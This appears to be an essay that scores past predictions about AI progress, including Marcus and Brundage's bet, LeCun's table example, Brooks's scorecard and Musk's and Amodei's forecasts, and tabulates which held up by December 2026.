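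Programs matched radiologists at spotting some abnormalities within Hinton's five years. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. A hospital that can read scans faster may also order more of them. Hinton's advice depended on a forecast about the whole job, and a hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of staff.

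### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published his best-known sceptical essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in March 2022. He has since said its key claim was that "pure scaling", or adding data and computing power to existing language models, would not bring AGI. In Fortune (2025) he compared the scaling laws, which relate a model's size to how well it predicts text, to Moore's law about computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He also recalled being mocked by LeCun, then at Meta, who replied that AI was not hitting a wall and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance, and by Sam Altman, who wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

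Nobody has refuted the claim about pure scaling, and LeCun now says something similar. The claim hasn't been fully tested either, because developers added reinforcement learning long before they had run out of ways to scale. The essay's title has held up less well than its argument. Reasoning models are also deep learning, so a reader who took the title to mean that deep learning would soon stop improving was badly misled.

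A few months later, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus wrote that human-level AI was "likely decades away". It is too early to judge that forecast. He also listed current failures, including an image generator that drew astronauts riding horses when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Later systems can draw the horse on top, but Marcus had not said they never would. He did predict that investment would dry up if AI remained unreliable, but it has grown enormously even though AI is still unreliable in many ways.

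An earlier article by Marcus, from January 2020, comes closer to saying that a method could not work. It listed simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Marcus took the failures as evidence that learning from huge amounts of text was not enough. In *My Bet* (2022), the essayist Scott Alexander put the same questions to an advanced version of GPT-3, along with similar new ones in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. That model did much better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 later answered all the questions Alexander had used. At least for counting trophies, the improvement came mostly from more of the same kind of training.

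### Five tasks for Musk and ten for Brundage

When Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Vivek Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) listed five tasks and said an AI would have to do at least three of them to count as AGI. Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not respond.

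In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. They left out cooking and other physical tasks, partly because advances in hardware are unpredictable. A panel of judges will decide what is feasible, allowing roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

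The judges have not ruled on anything yet, so the last column is an estimate.

| Task | Also offered to Musk? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Yes, in a simpler form | Plausible, but without a decisive test |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Probably met |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | No | Unclear, since models still invent facts |
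| Master almost any new video game within hours | No | Met for simple games, unclear for most others |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Met for length, not shown for "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Not shown |
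| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | No | Arguable, because of the results in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Yes | Probably met |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes (Musk only) | Not met |

The evidence is strongest for the proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Marcus and Brundage's test would require success on all 20 papers chosen from different areas of mathematics, but it no longer looks daunting after those two projects.

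For the code, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that models can often complete very large programming jobs if checking the result is easy and takes few resources. The operating system that copies of Fable 5.2 wrote was surely longer than 10,000 lines. But the bet requires reliably bug-free code, a standard few human programmers would accept for themselves.

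If AI cannot write prize-winning books and screenplays by the deadline, it must complete all eight other tasks for Brundage to win. Even with a 90% chance on each, and assuming the chances were independent, he would win only 43% of the time. He also staked $20,000 against $2,000, so he would need to be more than 91% sure of winning to expect a profit. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. They put the chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030 at 96%.

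The bet Marcus offered Musk was much easier for AI to win than his later one with Brundage. AI already appears to have passed two of the three tasks it needed, those on novels and proofs, and passing either the film or the code task now would complete the set three years before Musk's date. Marcus might have lost that bet without believing that AGI existed. The later list includes four tasks that both men describe as pushing the limits of the most proficient people, so Marcus could now win against a machine that does nearly everything most adults can do at a computer. He and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but seven would not necessarily be evidence against it.

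### LeCun's table

LeCun made the clearest prediction in January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He said that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as "your GPT 5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he believed that no text in the world explains this.

Language models could answer such questions about a year after the prediction. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) used the prediction as an example of misplaced doubt about deep learning, because GPT-4 answers such questions easily. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but GPT-3.5, trained only on text, could answer the questions too.

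LeCun mistakenly assumed that a model can learn from text only what the text states. He may have been right that hardly anyone writes down that objects on a table move with it, but people do write about spilling coffee by knocking a table and about moving a desk with a lamp still on it. A model that predicts such sentences well has to pick up the regularity behind them.

His broader view that machines need to learn how the world works from something richer than text, such as video, has not failed in the same way. Describing what happens to a falling cup is easier than catching it. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, published in February 2026, offers some support for his view. It describes models trained to build stable towers, some by trial and error and others by studying ideal sequences of moves. Both groups became almost perfect at the tasks they had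 practised, but neither could reliably do new physical tasks. However, the robot tasks that Fable 5.2 managed without explicit training are evidence against his view.

LeCun also seems to have been wrong about the order of events. He ranked basic physics as the first problem for AI to solve. He put the abilities that separate people from other animals at about number 634, and many think those abilities are language and logical reasoning. Machines have since proved famous theorems, but they are still worse than a house cat at jumping onto a shelf without breaking anything.

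### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dozens of dated predictions about AI, robots, cars and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He labelled most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime". In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concludes that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

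Brooks's scepticism about robots looks justified. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry parcels from a van into the house as a regular service. In mid-2026, eighteen months early, he marked both predictions as correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* because he had not seen a robot convincingly demonstrate either task.

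Brooks was less successful at predicting language models. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already in print, and he counts LLMs as fulfilling that prediction. The transformer paper had already been published, but LLMs are a form of deep learning, and Brooks admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He had also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, but the agents that arrived mostly lacked long-term memory.

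Two features of Brooks's scorecard make his predictions look more accurate than they were. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true automatically if progress is slow, and Brooks chose that form for most of the difficult cases. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what people originally promised. For instance, he predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have driverless taxis that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo already seems to offer this, at least within a limited area. Brooks replies that Waymo's cars depend on people who send them instructions remotely and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

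This is a reasonable point about the technology, but "driverless" normally means there is no driver. He agreed to count cars with remote help when judging a different prediction, that fifty cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so the generous standard does not weaken that prediction.

### Musk's moving date and Amodei's 90%

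Musk's forecasts became bolder after 2022. In a 2024 interview quoted in Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus again offered a bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise it to $10 million. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marks the forecast "mostly false" but cautions that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure", a forecast that has a few weeks left to run.

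Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more precise forecast in March 2025: AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor marks this false too, and adds that the number of lines is the wrong measure. Whether Amodei was very wrong or only a little early depends on whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but it was nowhere near writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025. Someone running an ordinary software firm would have assumed the forecast included their firm, and would have been misled.

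### The "Bear Case"

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) gave one of the most detailed sceptical forecasts of the reasoning-model era. Ruthenis expected none of the known ways of improving AI to lead to AGI, and predicted that reinforcement learning would work where answers are easy to check but would generalise poorly elsewhere. Ruthenis also expected language models to become useful tools, and reports of AI producing innovations by itself to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis nevertheless guessed that somebody would find the missing ideas within 5 to 15 years, and expected the resulting AGI to kill everyone.

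Several of the supporting predictions were wrong, some too optimistic about AI and others too pessimistic. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but AI did not beat the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added after the essay appeared, until September 2026. But the essay also said that agents broke down once a program became complex, and that they were "as terrible" at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5. That is hard to reconcile with an operating system that AI wrote over eight days. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 were also real innovations, many of them produced from a single prompt.

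Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and might invalidate the rest of the essay. Mathematics has not been solved, but it is much closer than Ruthenis expected.

The central claim is still undecided, because most of AI's successes are in work that is easy to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by letting AI manage a real café and shop, where it deals with staff, suppliers and government forms. If the known methods produce an AI that can manage a café competently, Ruthenis will have been wrong on the most important point.

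### Predictions that fewer people remember

People remember Simon's and Hinton's predictions, and LeCun's about the table, largely because they failed, so famous cases exaggerate how often forecasters are wrong. Lists compiled in advance or marked every year are better evidence, though they have biases too. Of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor marks, one was correct, one was partly correct, and nine failed because they expected too much of AI. The twelfth, her own, failed because she underestimated reasoning models and suspected that some easy word puzzle would still defeat them. She warns that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be those who expect striking progress.

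Some of the over-optimistic forecasts in her list were nearly right a year later. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools about eleven months later. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of success on 12-hour software tasks.

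In 2022 two careful sceptics, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones was reached by the end of 2025. They too appear to have lost, because models had passed the list's test of competition mathematics and, on a loose reading of the terms, won its olympiad gold medal. Another milestone, a robot that could empty a dishwasher reliably at nearly human speed, was not reached in time.

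### Both sides in one table

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists within 5 or perhaps 10 years, so stop training them | Wrong about the job |
| Brooks | 2018 | No robots giving elderly people varied physical help before 2028 | Very likely right |
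| Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Wrong on an ordinary reading |
| LeCun | 2022 | A text-trained model will never learn that objects move with a table | Wrong |
| Marcus | 2022 | Pure scaling will not bring AGI | Not refuted, not fully tested |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | 2022 | At most one listed milestone by the end of 2025 | Apparently wrong |
| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
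| Marcus | 2025 | No single system does more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within six months | Wrong for software in general |
| Schrittwieser | 2025 | Models able to work for full days by mid-2026 | Right for software, at 50% success |
| Ruthenis | 2025 | Known methods will not reach AGI | Open, with several supporting predictions wrong |

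The table roughly fits the common view that sceptics are wrong when they deny a specific ability and enthusiasts are wrong when they give a date for AGI. But that pattern was almost inevitable, given the kinds of prediction involved. A claim that a machine will *never* do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right, so only the failures get counted. And as long as AGI has not arrived, every date for it that has passed must be wrong, even if AGI is only a day away.

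Comparing predictions by subject is more informative. Sceptics have mostly been wrong about what neural networks could not learn in language, reasoning or mathematics. They have been much more accurate about robots and about how soon AI would take over a whole job. Brooks's best predictions are in this second group, as is the dishwasher prediction. Marcus's correct prediction is an exception because his ten tasks are all intellectual, but it covered only the year ahead and set a demanding standard for AI to meet.

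### What follows for present claims

Sceptics who now say that language models can never learn lasting skills from experience are making the same kind of claim as LeCun. It could be true, but one model's failures have been a poor guide to what later models cannot learn, so these sceptics need an argument that would still apply after more training or a modest change in method. Doubts about household robots, or about whole professions vanishing within a few years, deserve more trust, though recent progress in controlling robots is a reason to check them often.

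Failed predictions of AGI are a reason to doubt new dates from the same forecasters, such as Musk. They are still poor evidence about when AGI will come, because they would have failed whether it came in 2028 or in 2080. Sceptics have a poor record on particular abilities, but that does not prove that AGI is near. For example, the chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted did eventually arrive, but it could only play chess.

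Predictions of a measured quantity are easier to check and have sometimes been close. In January 2026, when the best score on Epoch AI's capability index was 154, one forecaster predicted that it would reach 169 by the end of the year. It reached 174 in November, five points above the prediction. At the pace the forecaster had noted, 15.5 points a year, five points is about four months of progress.
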